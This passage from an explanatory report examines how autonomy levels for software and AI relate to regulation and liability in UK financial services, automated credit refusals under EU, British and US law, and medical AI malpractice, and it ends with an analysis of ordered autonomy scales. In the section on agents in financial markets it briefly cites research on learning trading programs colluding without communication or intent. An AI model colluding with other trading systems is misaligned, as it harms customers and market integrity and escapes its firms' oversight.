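A new edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), followed on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents recommend actions that people decide on and carry out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), and only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute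 trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Both surveys report 2%, but the earlier figure is a share of AI uses and the later one a share of firms, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that nothing changed. By contrast, CIO Dive reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The Alliance's survey and the later 2% survey probably define autonomy differently. Neither is a good guide to automation in trading, where a router like SMARS follows fixed rules and might not count as AI.

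### What regulators want from AI agents

In December 2025 Rathi said the FCA would not write AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months", as Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports. In a review for the FCA published in July 2026, Sheldon Mills expects AI agents to manage customers' money within agreed limits. Mills said the regulator would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Rathi told the parliamentary committee in October that the FCA was not asking for new powers yet.

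The FCA published examples of good and poor practice that month, alongside a speech by its chief data officer, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The examples create no new obligations, but Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will expect more of firms as their AI becomes more autonomous. The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses. It plans a framework for financial agents that covers their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, none of which requires a numbered level.

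Some firms doubt that a human can approve everything an agent does. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. In the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a joint industry group went further and suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. Both ideas are familiar from trading, and Knight's experience supports them, provided that the limit can stop the software.

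Limits on each firm do not address risks that arise when agents at different firms interact. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) expects most institutions to restrict agents to tasks such as preparing orders, and it treats an agent's autonomy and how closely firms' reactions are linked as separate parameters. If both are high, many firms could sell at once and make prices swing. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites Wharton research that raised concerns about collusion among trading programs that learned by trial and error, even without communication or intent to collude. A broker's pre-trade checks would catch neither problem if every agent stayed within its own limits.

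## Automated credit decisions

Limits on automated trading mainly protect the firm and the market. In lending, the applicant has the most at stake but does not operate the software and usually never sees it. Lawmakers have therefore concentrated on what applicants can demand when software contributes to a refusal. Their rules use thresholds instead of autonomy levels, so a rule either applies to a decision or does not.

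### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a €5,000 loan. The lender's software takes her income, spending and debts from the form and looks up her payment history in a credit database. It combines these into a score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay, based on how similar borrowers have repaid. The lender approves scores of 620 or more, refuses those below 540, and refers the rest to an underwriter, an employee who examines the application. The woman scores 530, partly because a missed phone bill took 30 points off her score, and she receives a refusal notice within seconds.

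The score has no effect until the lender sets a cut-off. Lowering the bottom cut-off to 520 would send the applicant to an underwriter without any change to the scoring software.

Suppose 10,000 people apply. The software approves 6,000, refuses 1,500 and refers 2,500 to underwriters, who approve 1,500 and refuse 1,000. No human looked at 1,500 of the 2,500 refusals, or 60%.

The lender then changes its policy so that underwriters review only refusals. It replaces the two cut-offs with a single one at 570. The software approves the 7,500 applicants who reach it, and an underwriter checks each of the other 2,500 before the lender refuses them.

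| | Three bands | Only refusals reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by software alone | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Examined by an underwriter | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Refused by software alone | 1,500 | 0 |
| Share decided by software alone | 75% | 75% |

The software decides the same share of cases under both policies, but it can no longer refuse anyone and can now approve 1,500 borderline applicants. A single level would not show this change, because both policies are "conditionally autonomous" by the IMDRF's definition and fit Roos Level 3.

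The second policy also has drawbacks for applicants. Some of the 1,500 borderline borrowers may get a loan they cannot repay, which an underwriter might have prevented. Underwriters may also review refusals only superficially. At ten minutes each, 2,500 reviews take about 417 hours, but at 30 seconds each they take about 21 hours. If the underwriters uphold every refusal, the lender refuses as many people as before, but can truthfully tell them that a person reviewed their case.

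### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 clearly covers the 1,500 automatic refusals.

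A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant must then at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the information, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

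The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would also have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender making the decision generally did not have the information about the score, and SCHUFA, which did, claimed not to make decisions.

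Adding an underwriter is therefore not a reliable way around Article 22 when the score comes from an outside agency. If the underwriters refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the agency has already made a decision under Article 22. The judgment applies less directly to a lender that calculates its own scores, since the Court wanted to close a gap that arises when two companies split the work. For that lender, the main question is whether the underwriter's review is enough to stop the decision from being "solely" automated.

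"Strongly" is a matter of degree, and the judgment doesn't give a percentage. If underwriters overturned 25 of the 2,500 provisional refusals, the score would determine the outcome in 99% of those cases. If they overturned 500, it would do so in 80%. A rate of 99% seems to meet the description "almost all cases", but whether 80% does is debatable.

A low rate of changes also does not prove that review is nominal. The underwriters may be approving refusals unread, or they may be reading carefully and finding that the score is usually right. A lender could test this by having underwriters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they disagreed with the software much more often than in their usual reviews, the score was probably influencing those reviews.

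Article 22 of the GDPR may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on amending the regulation (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing text applies for now.

### Explanations and reasons

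An applicant can hardly contest a decision she does not understand. The CJEU's second judgment on credit scoring, summarised in the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerned a mobile phone operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the score alone would not have explained the refusal.

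The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant above could learn that without the missed phone bill she would have scored 560, enough to reach an underwriter under the three-band policy. This is much more useful to her than a list of weights, and she can check whether she missed the bill.

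A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. SCHUFA's blanket reply about its factors and weights would therefore no longer be enough.

Under American law, a lender's main duty applies when it refuses credit, whether software or a person made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "Missed payment on a phone account" would be an acceptable reason if that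 was what counted against her.

If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Neither law entitles her to have a person reconsider a loan that software refused.

### The new European and British thresholds

The EU's new consumer credit directive has a much lower threshold than Article 22. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. All 10,000 applicants have this right under either policy, because software scores each of them. An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her without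 delay and, if it used automated processing, inform her of her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) confirms that Ireland's regulations took effect on the later date. The directive also removes the old €200 minimum and covers many "buy now, pay later" products. Lenders have the least reason to pay an underwriter to review these small loans.

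In Britain, by contrast, solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the lender provides safeguards, as Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change on 5 February 2026 by replacing the British version of Article 22. The lender must at least give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

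The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The same section sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An underwriter who could change a refusal but never reads the file would be enough human involvement under the weaker test, but should not be under the one for lenders. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, but the Act itself does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs.

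The table shows how each rule applies to the people the lender refuses, assuming that the lender calculates its own scores and that underwriters uphold all 2,500 refusals under the second policy.

| Rule | What triggers it | Refusals covered, three bands | Refusals covered, only refusals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision | 1,500 | None, if the review is genuine |
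| British reform | No meaningful human involvement | 1,500 | None, if the review is meaningful |
| EU credit directive | Assessment involves automated processing | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| American duty to give reasons | Refusal of credit | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Unlike the first two rules, the last two do not depend on how well the underwriters do their work, so a lender gains nothing under them by adding a nominal reviewer.

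The EU's AI Act adds duties for the scoring software itself. It classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output and must be aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted an amending law on 29 June 2026, which moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (see also the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if an underwriter reviews every result, so "high-risk" is not an autonomy grade.

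### Whether grades would catch nominal review

A threshold gives applicants a right they can use. The woman in the example knows that the lender refused her, and the notice must tell her if software assessed her, but she does not know how long an underwriter spent on her file or how often underwriters change a result. If her right to a review depended on the lender's autonomy level, she would first have to establish that level from records only the lender has.

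A threshold is weak because a lender only has to get past it. Under a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a lender whose underwriters spend 30 seconds on each refusal will want the same treatment as one whose underwriters spend ten minutes, and an applicant cannot easily tell the two apart. A graded scheme could give these lenders different grades by recording what the underwriter sees, how much time she has, whether she may approve the loan herself and how often she departs from the score.

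Those measures can also mislead. A lender could raise its rate of changed decisions by setting a cut-off so strict that underwriters have many obvious mistakes to correct. Grades are therefore more useful to a supervisor who can inspect the files than to an applicant who wants a second review. The directive's low threshold protects the applicant better, because it gives her a right to another review however good the first one was.

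### The applicant's power to contest

SAE levels divide driving between a system and its user. In a credit decision, the lender is the user and the applicant is the person assessed, so an SAE-type scale has no place for the applicant's power to contest the result. The autonomous levels in Appendix S do depend on when someone can object, but that person is a clinician, not the patient.

An applicant who contests a decision can make the lender review it, but she cannot override it. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, the review need not lead to credit. The reviewer's power is also limited, because Article 18 allows a lender to lend only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. An underwriter who sympathises with an applicant therefore still needs evidence that the first assessment was wrong.

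Approvals are harder to undo than refusals, which can be reopened at the applicant's request. Once a lender has signed the agreement, the directive bars it from cancelling the loan or changing it to the borrower's detriment on the grounds that its assessment was wrong, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. If underwriters review only refusals, 7,500 approvals become binding on the lender without an underwriter having seen them.

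A right to contest may also produce better reviews than routine checking. If one in ten of the 2,500 refused applicants asked for a review, the underwriters' 417 hours would allow about 100 minutes for each of the 250 cases. The applicants could also supply facts missing from the file, such as proof that they had paid the phone bill. But the other 2,250 would get no second look, and some of them may not have understood the notice or may have assumed that the computer must be right.

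## Liability and the autonomy level

A refused borrower can ask the lender to look again, but a patient injured by a wrong decision usually wants compensation and has to find someone who owes it. The two main kinds of claim are malpractice and product liability. Malpractice is a professional's failure to take due care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which compares the clinician with a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty. Product liability is a manufacturer's responsibility for harm from a defective product, such as one with a faulty design or inadequate warnings.

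Several proposals would shift liability from the clinician to the developer as the software makes more decisions by itself.

### Proposals that tie liability to autonomy

In 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept" liability for harm that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. Under the policy, developers should also carry medical liability insurance and write the obligation into their agreements with users. Tyroch (2026) reprints the policy in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution proposed to one of the AMA's sections.

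The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. By the same principle, a hospital that forces doctors to use a system should bear all the liability if its order prevents them from reducing the risk. In a later policy, the AMA added that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it.

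The principle is persuasive for retinal screening because a primary care physician who cannot read a retina could do little to prevent the next missed case, while the developer could retrain the software. But the AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from the principle, and its policies do not bind courts.

The policy also depends heavily on what counts as autonomous. The AMA's own billing taxonomy classes IDx-DR as autonomous, which would make its developer liable for a misdiagnosis. On Shujaat's scale, the same program is closest to Level 2, where a clinician approves each recommendation and would be the more natural defendant. In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. If developers followed that advice, the liability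 rule for autonomous systems would rarely apply, and physicians would keep most of the risk.

Bitterman and her co-authors proposed that liability vary with the level of autonomy. At Bitterman Levels 1 and 2, the clinician makes the judgment and is liable for it. For autonomous software, they cite the AMA's recommendation that developers be liable. At Level 3, where a clinician stands by as backup, liability depends on whether the software caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in. Festor's table does not distinguish between these cases, because it lists only the AI as responsible from Level 3 upwards.

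### A developer that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has accepted the AMA's rule. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary presenting the company's position, states that the company assumes liability for the software's performance because the software is fully autonomous. *Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology* reported that the company, then called IDx, had bought insurance to cover injuries to patients.

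Abramoff and colleagues define autonomous AI partly by its creator's acceptance of liability. Under this definition, IDx-DR would stop being autonomous if the company withdrew that acceptance, even though clinicians still would not be reading the photographs. Buyers can sensibly insist that the creator accept liability, but the definition is not evidence that liability follows autonomy, because it makes accepting liability a condition of autonomy.

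A developer's liability depends partly on its contract with the hospital. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, explain that a developer may be in breach of contract if its system does not meet the agreed specification. The developer can also negotiate a cap on its total liability, or require the hospital to cover harm that hospital staff cause.

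In the earlier calculation for 1,000 patients, IDx-DR missed 25 people with the disease while performing as well as it had in its pivotal trial. A promise to pay for harm from misdiagnosis would cover all 25, but a promise that the software meets its specification would cover none.

### One missed bleed at Bitterman Level 3

Suppose a hospital uses software that reports head scans by itself at night and calls a radiologist when its confidence is below 90%. A man has a scan after a fall and has a bleed in the brain, but nobody treats it until morning, and he suffers permanent damage. The table applies the Bitterman rule to four versions of that night.

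| What happened | Who caused the error | What the patient would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The software reported "no bleed" with 97% confidence and called nobody | Software | That a defect in its design or warnings led to the miss |
| The software called the radiologist, who read the scan and saw no bleed | Radiologist | That a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen it |
| The software called the radiologist, who was busy and opened the scan three hours later | Unclear | That the radiologist was careless, or that the hospital gave her too many scans to cover |
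| The software called the radiologist and displayed "probably normal", and she agreed | Unclear | That a competent radiologist would have rejected the suggestion, or that the display was defective |

In every version, he must also prove that earlier treatment would have prevented at least some of the damage.

The first version is harder than it looks, because a wrong answer does not prove a defect. If the developer told the hospital that the software misses two bleeds in 100, a single miss is consistent with a product that works as described. The patient would need more evidence, for example that the developer tested the software on too few people like him. Hashimoto and colleagues list coding errors, biased training data and undisclosed limits on use as possible grounds for a claim.

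He would also need records that only the hospital and the developer have, including the software version, the confidence score, the time of the alert and what the radiologist saw on the screen. Without them, he could not tell which version of events happened that night or use the Bitterman rule to identify a defendant.

The last two versions are hard because more than one party contributed to the injury. Hashimoto and colleagues describe how failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon can combine to cause a single injury. A hospital may be negligent if it deploys software without vetting it or fails to install updates. The Bitterman rule mentions only the software and the clinician, not the hospital.

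### American courts and approved devices

SAE calls its levels technical, not legal, and a court deciding the case of the missed bleed would likewise base its decision on what each party did and what duties it had, not on the system's level. There is little direct precedent, according to Hashimoto and colleagues, but courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, reasoning that a physician must verify critical information. *Behind the mask* reported in 2023 that American courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to the developers of healthcare software. Both tendencies make it easier to hold the clinician liable than the developer.

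Autonomy can still increase a developer's exposure to liability indirectly. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* cautions that a company may lose this defence if its software identifies images as normal and no physician then reviews them.

Federal law can shield a device manufacturer from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery, and the Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer under state law over the device's safety. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The Court reasoned that this approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, which override, or preempt, different requirements under state law. A patient can still sue under state law if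 the manufacturer violated the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design. Manufacturers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally lack this protection.

The Court justified preemption by arguing that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients who benefited from the same design. That concern is reasonable, but preemption leaves the injured patient with fewer claims against the maker of a more carefully reviewed product. Sedasys had premarket approval, so preemption could have limited the claims of a patient it harmed. Yang and colleagues expected that highly autonomous surgical robots might need the same approval. If they do, greater autonomy could protect developers in the cases where the AMA wants them to pay, while the surgeon and the hospital could still be sued for malpractice.

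IDx-DR reached the market by another route, called De Novo, which *Riegel* did not address.

### The European directive and the withdrawn proposal

European law does not scale liability to the autonomy level a manufacturer declares for CE marking, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review of barriers to medical AI. The European Parliament had urged a similar kind of scaling in a 2017 resolution, under which whoever trained a system would bear more responsibility the more autonomous it was or the more it could learn.

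The EU instead revised its general law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

*Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the 2022 proposal for the directive as removing the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. The adopted text is more limited. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.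 Access to the developer's records could help the man with the missed bleed more than any rule about levels.

The directive applies to both assistive and autonomous software. Autonomy may still affect liability, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and what they can expect depends partly on its intended use. A court might reasonably demand more of software sold to report scans on its own than of the same software sold as a second reader.

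The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against users of AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend mainly on national law. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review of the European position, notes that a physician does not guarantee a device against technical errors.

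### Responsibility by authorisation in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility without using the SAE levels. A vehicle qualifies for authorisation if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. This test resembles SAE's third question, except that the government must be satisfied that the vehicle passes, and the manufacturer's claim alone is not sufficient.

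Authorising a vehicle as self-driving has legal consequences. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is driving, but must take over after a proper request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has its own duties.

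Compensation follows a separate rule. Under a 2018 Act, when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to find a defect in the software first.

A medical version could authorise software to report scans without a radiologist and name the company responsible for the reports. This would settle responsibility in advance, whereas the man with the missed bleed has to reconstruct it afterwards. But a car crash is usually obvious, while a patient with a missed disease may have been ill already, so even with a named company there would still be a dispute over how much harm the delay caused. Utah's prescription pilot has state permission but still puts a physician's name on every renewal, so permission to automate does not by itself move responsibility away from the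 clinician.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but settlements depend partly on what a jury would probably decide. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults and analysed the responses of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the patient was harmed.

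Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

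| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article gives the third figure for German physicians as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

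In these experiments, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose gained little or no protection, although legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest when they kept to standard care. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose was the worst choice in every group. Among Americans, the penalty for doing so was 1.90 points in the first experiment but only 0.71 in the second.

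Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. The patient always came to harm, so the AI's advice turned out to be right whenever the doctor rejected it and wrong whenever the doctor accepted it. The participants also heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate as a jury would.

Radiology is a more direct test because the software either finds the abnormality or misses it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, each with different information about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed.

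| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants were told how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggested that people tend to think AI gets everything right and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains the last row well but the third row less well, because an AI believed to be almost perfect should be a better excuse for missing the same bleed. Participants may instead have taken a low error rate as evidence that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

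The same researchers then varied the workflow. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

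In both workflows, the software would be at Level 2 on the radiology scale and the radiologist would make the same mistake. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk without changing the level, although a second reading takes time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

None of these experiments tests the main proposal, because a doctor always made the final decision and participants did not divide the blame between doctor and developer. They do expose a problem with relying on a clinician as backup. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warned that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. Saenz and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, expect courts to favour physicians who follow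 rigorously validated autonomous systems. If they are right, a backup clinician who suspects an error will be legally safer keeping quiet, unless the error is obvious.

### Shared liability, insurance and no-fault funds

Other schemes try to compensate the patient without first settling whose error it was. Under enterprise liability, the organisation that provides the care is liable for all the harm. A shared version would make the hospital and the developer jointly liable and let them divide the cost. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours shared, strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The man with the missed bleed could then claim compensation without knowing whether the software or the radiologist had failed.

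*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* points to a precedent in aviation, the Montreal Convention, which makes airlines liable by default so that the companies involved cannot avoid paying by blaming one another. The hospital would be the obvious counterpart in medicine because the patient already deals with it. But a small clinic could end up paying for a flaw it had no way of finding, especially if its contract caps what it can recover from the developer.

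Insurance can ensure that money is available, but ordinary liability insurance pays only once someone is liable or agrees to settle. Lower premiums could also encourage safer software, though insurers have few claims from which to estimate a new product's risk.

A no-fault fund compensates injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand's no-fault accident compensation scheme covers injuries from medical treatment and largely rules out lawsuits for damages. The United States has a narrower fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose.

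A similar levy on scans could be small. If software read a million scans a year and its misses seriously harmed 200 people, average compensation of $50,000 would cost $10 a scan before administrative costs. But a flat levy would charge a careless developer as much as a careful one, so the fund would have to track each product's errors and adjust the charge.

The fund would also have to decide which misses count as injuries. Every screening test misses some disease, and many of the patients affected would have fared no better with an earlier diagnosis. The fund could not pay only for misses beyond the expected error rate, because it could not tell which misses those were. If it paid for every harmful miss, it would compensate patients for a miss by software but not for the same miss by a radiologist.

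## Whether one ordered scale can describe all these systems

A contract or insurance policy that refers to "Level 3" has to name the scale, because the number means something different on each of these five scales. The table is ordered roughly from most to least human involvement.

| Scale | What the machine does at Level 3 | What people do | Levels above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Generates a strategy and carries it out | Choose or approve the strategy first | 2 |
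| SAE | Drives and watches the road within its domain | Take over when asked | 2 |
| Festor | Changes the dose and asks for help when uncertain | Stay available without watching | 1 |
| CPT, Appendix S | Starts treatment, which continues unless a clinician intervenes | Review its performance and step in if they object | None |
| Zhu | Runs a whole clinical workflow | Deal with exceptions | None |

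At Level 3 of the Yang scale, the robot waits for a human to settle its plan, but Zhu and colleagues call their Level 3 "Fully Autonomous Operation".

Levels on one scale can be converted to levels on another only if both scales put systems in the same order, and some scales do not. For example, on the Roos scale a robo-adviser ranks below software that only recommends investments, but on the SoK scale it ranks above it.

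### A test for "more autonomous"

One can compare systems from different fields by who performs each of seven functions: starting an action, interpreting the data, choosing what to do, executing the action, monitoring for trouble, vetoing the action and acting as the fallback. A function belongs to the machine if no person takes part in it during normal use. The veto counts as the machine's if nobody can stop the action before it takes effect.

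One system is then more autonomous than another only if its machine performs every function the other's does, and at least one more. This rule is strict, but unlike a points system, it doesn't require deciding how much weight to give choosing a drug versus injecting it.

With seven yes-or-no functions, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible profiles. A ladder of levels can include at most eight of them, because it starts with people performing all seven functions and each step up must give the machine at least one more. In general, k functions produce 2ᵏ profiles, and a ladder can include at most k + 1 of them.

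A different ladder would pass through different profiles, and people could hand over the seven functions one at a time in 5,040 orders. Most pairs of profiles cannot be ranked. For one system to rank at least as high as another, each function must be assigned to people in both, to the machine in both, or to the machine only in the higher one. Three possibilities for each of seven functions give 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, of which 128 compare a profile with itself. That leaves 2,059 rankable pairs out of 8,128, or about 25%.

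These figures are for possible profiles, and many of the 128 will never exist as products. A single ordered scale would work if all real systems fell on the same eight profiles.

A single level can show which functions a machine performs when functions pass to it in a fixed order, a pattern known as a Guttman scale after the sociologist Louis Guttman. In school arithmetic, for example, if every child who can do long division can also subtract, and every child who can subtract can also count, then a child with two of the three skills must be able to count and subtract. The number of skills is enough to identify them. The surgical scale LASR has this form, at least as it is defined.

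### How close the driving levels come

SAE International assigns levels by five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible sets of answers. Eight of these are impossible, because a system cannot control both steering and speed while controlling neither. SAE uses six of the remaining 24. Six is also the most levels that five questions allow if each level keeps every "yes" from the level below and adds at least one more.

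The driving levels have a practical order because each function largely depends on the one before. A system cannot respond to a cyclist unless it can brake or steer, and it cannot bring the car to a safe stop by itself unless it can watch the road.

Even the SAE levels do not rank every driving feature. Level 1 includes features that only steer and features that only control speed, which cannot be ranked against each other because they do different tasks. Automatic emergency braking would not fit the order at all, because it detects obstacles and responds to them while the driver does all the ordinary steering and speed control.

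SAE avoids this problem by restricting the levels to sustained driving. A medical scale with the same restriction would leave out the insulin pump that only suspends delivery when glucose is low.

The levels also do not cover every function in the seven-part test. At SAE Levels 1 to 5, a person decides whether to engage the system. SAE adds that a fleet of driverless vehicles may automate the timing, route and destination of trips, for purposes a dispatcher has set. A taxi that gets its next trip from fleet software and one that gets it from a human dispatcher could therefore both be SAE Level 4.

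### A retinal screen and an insulin pump

In medicine, the functions depend on one another much less than in driving. Software can interpret a photograph without being able to treat anybody, and a pump can deliver a drug without any information about the patient's next meal. The table applies the test once to IDx-DR and twice to a hybrid insulin pump, first over a whole day and then only overnight.

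| Function | Retinal screening | Hybrid pump, whole day | Hybrid pump, overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts each action | Clinic staff | Both: the user starts meal doses | Pump |
| Interprets the data | Software | Both: the user estimates carbohydrate | Pump |
| Chooses what to do | Physician | Both: the user decides on meal doses | Pump |
| Executes | Clinic and patient | Pump | Pump |
| Monitors for trouble | Software, by checking the photographs | Pump, by tracking glucose | Pump |
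| Can veto | Physician | User | User |
| Acts as fallback | Eye specialist | User | User |

Over a whole day, the retinal software interprets and monitors by itself, and the pump executes and monitors by itself. Each performs one function that the other doesn't, so neither is more autonomous. A scale that counted functions would put them on the same level, although the software never treats a patient and the pump delivers a potentially lethal drug.

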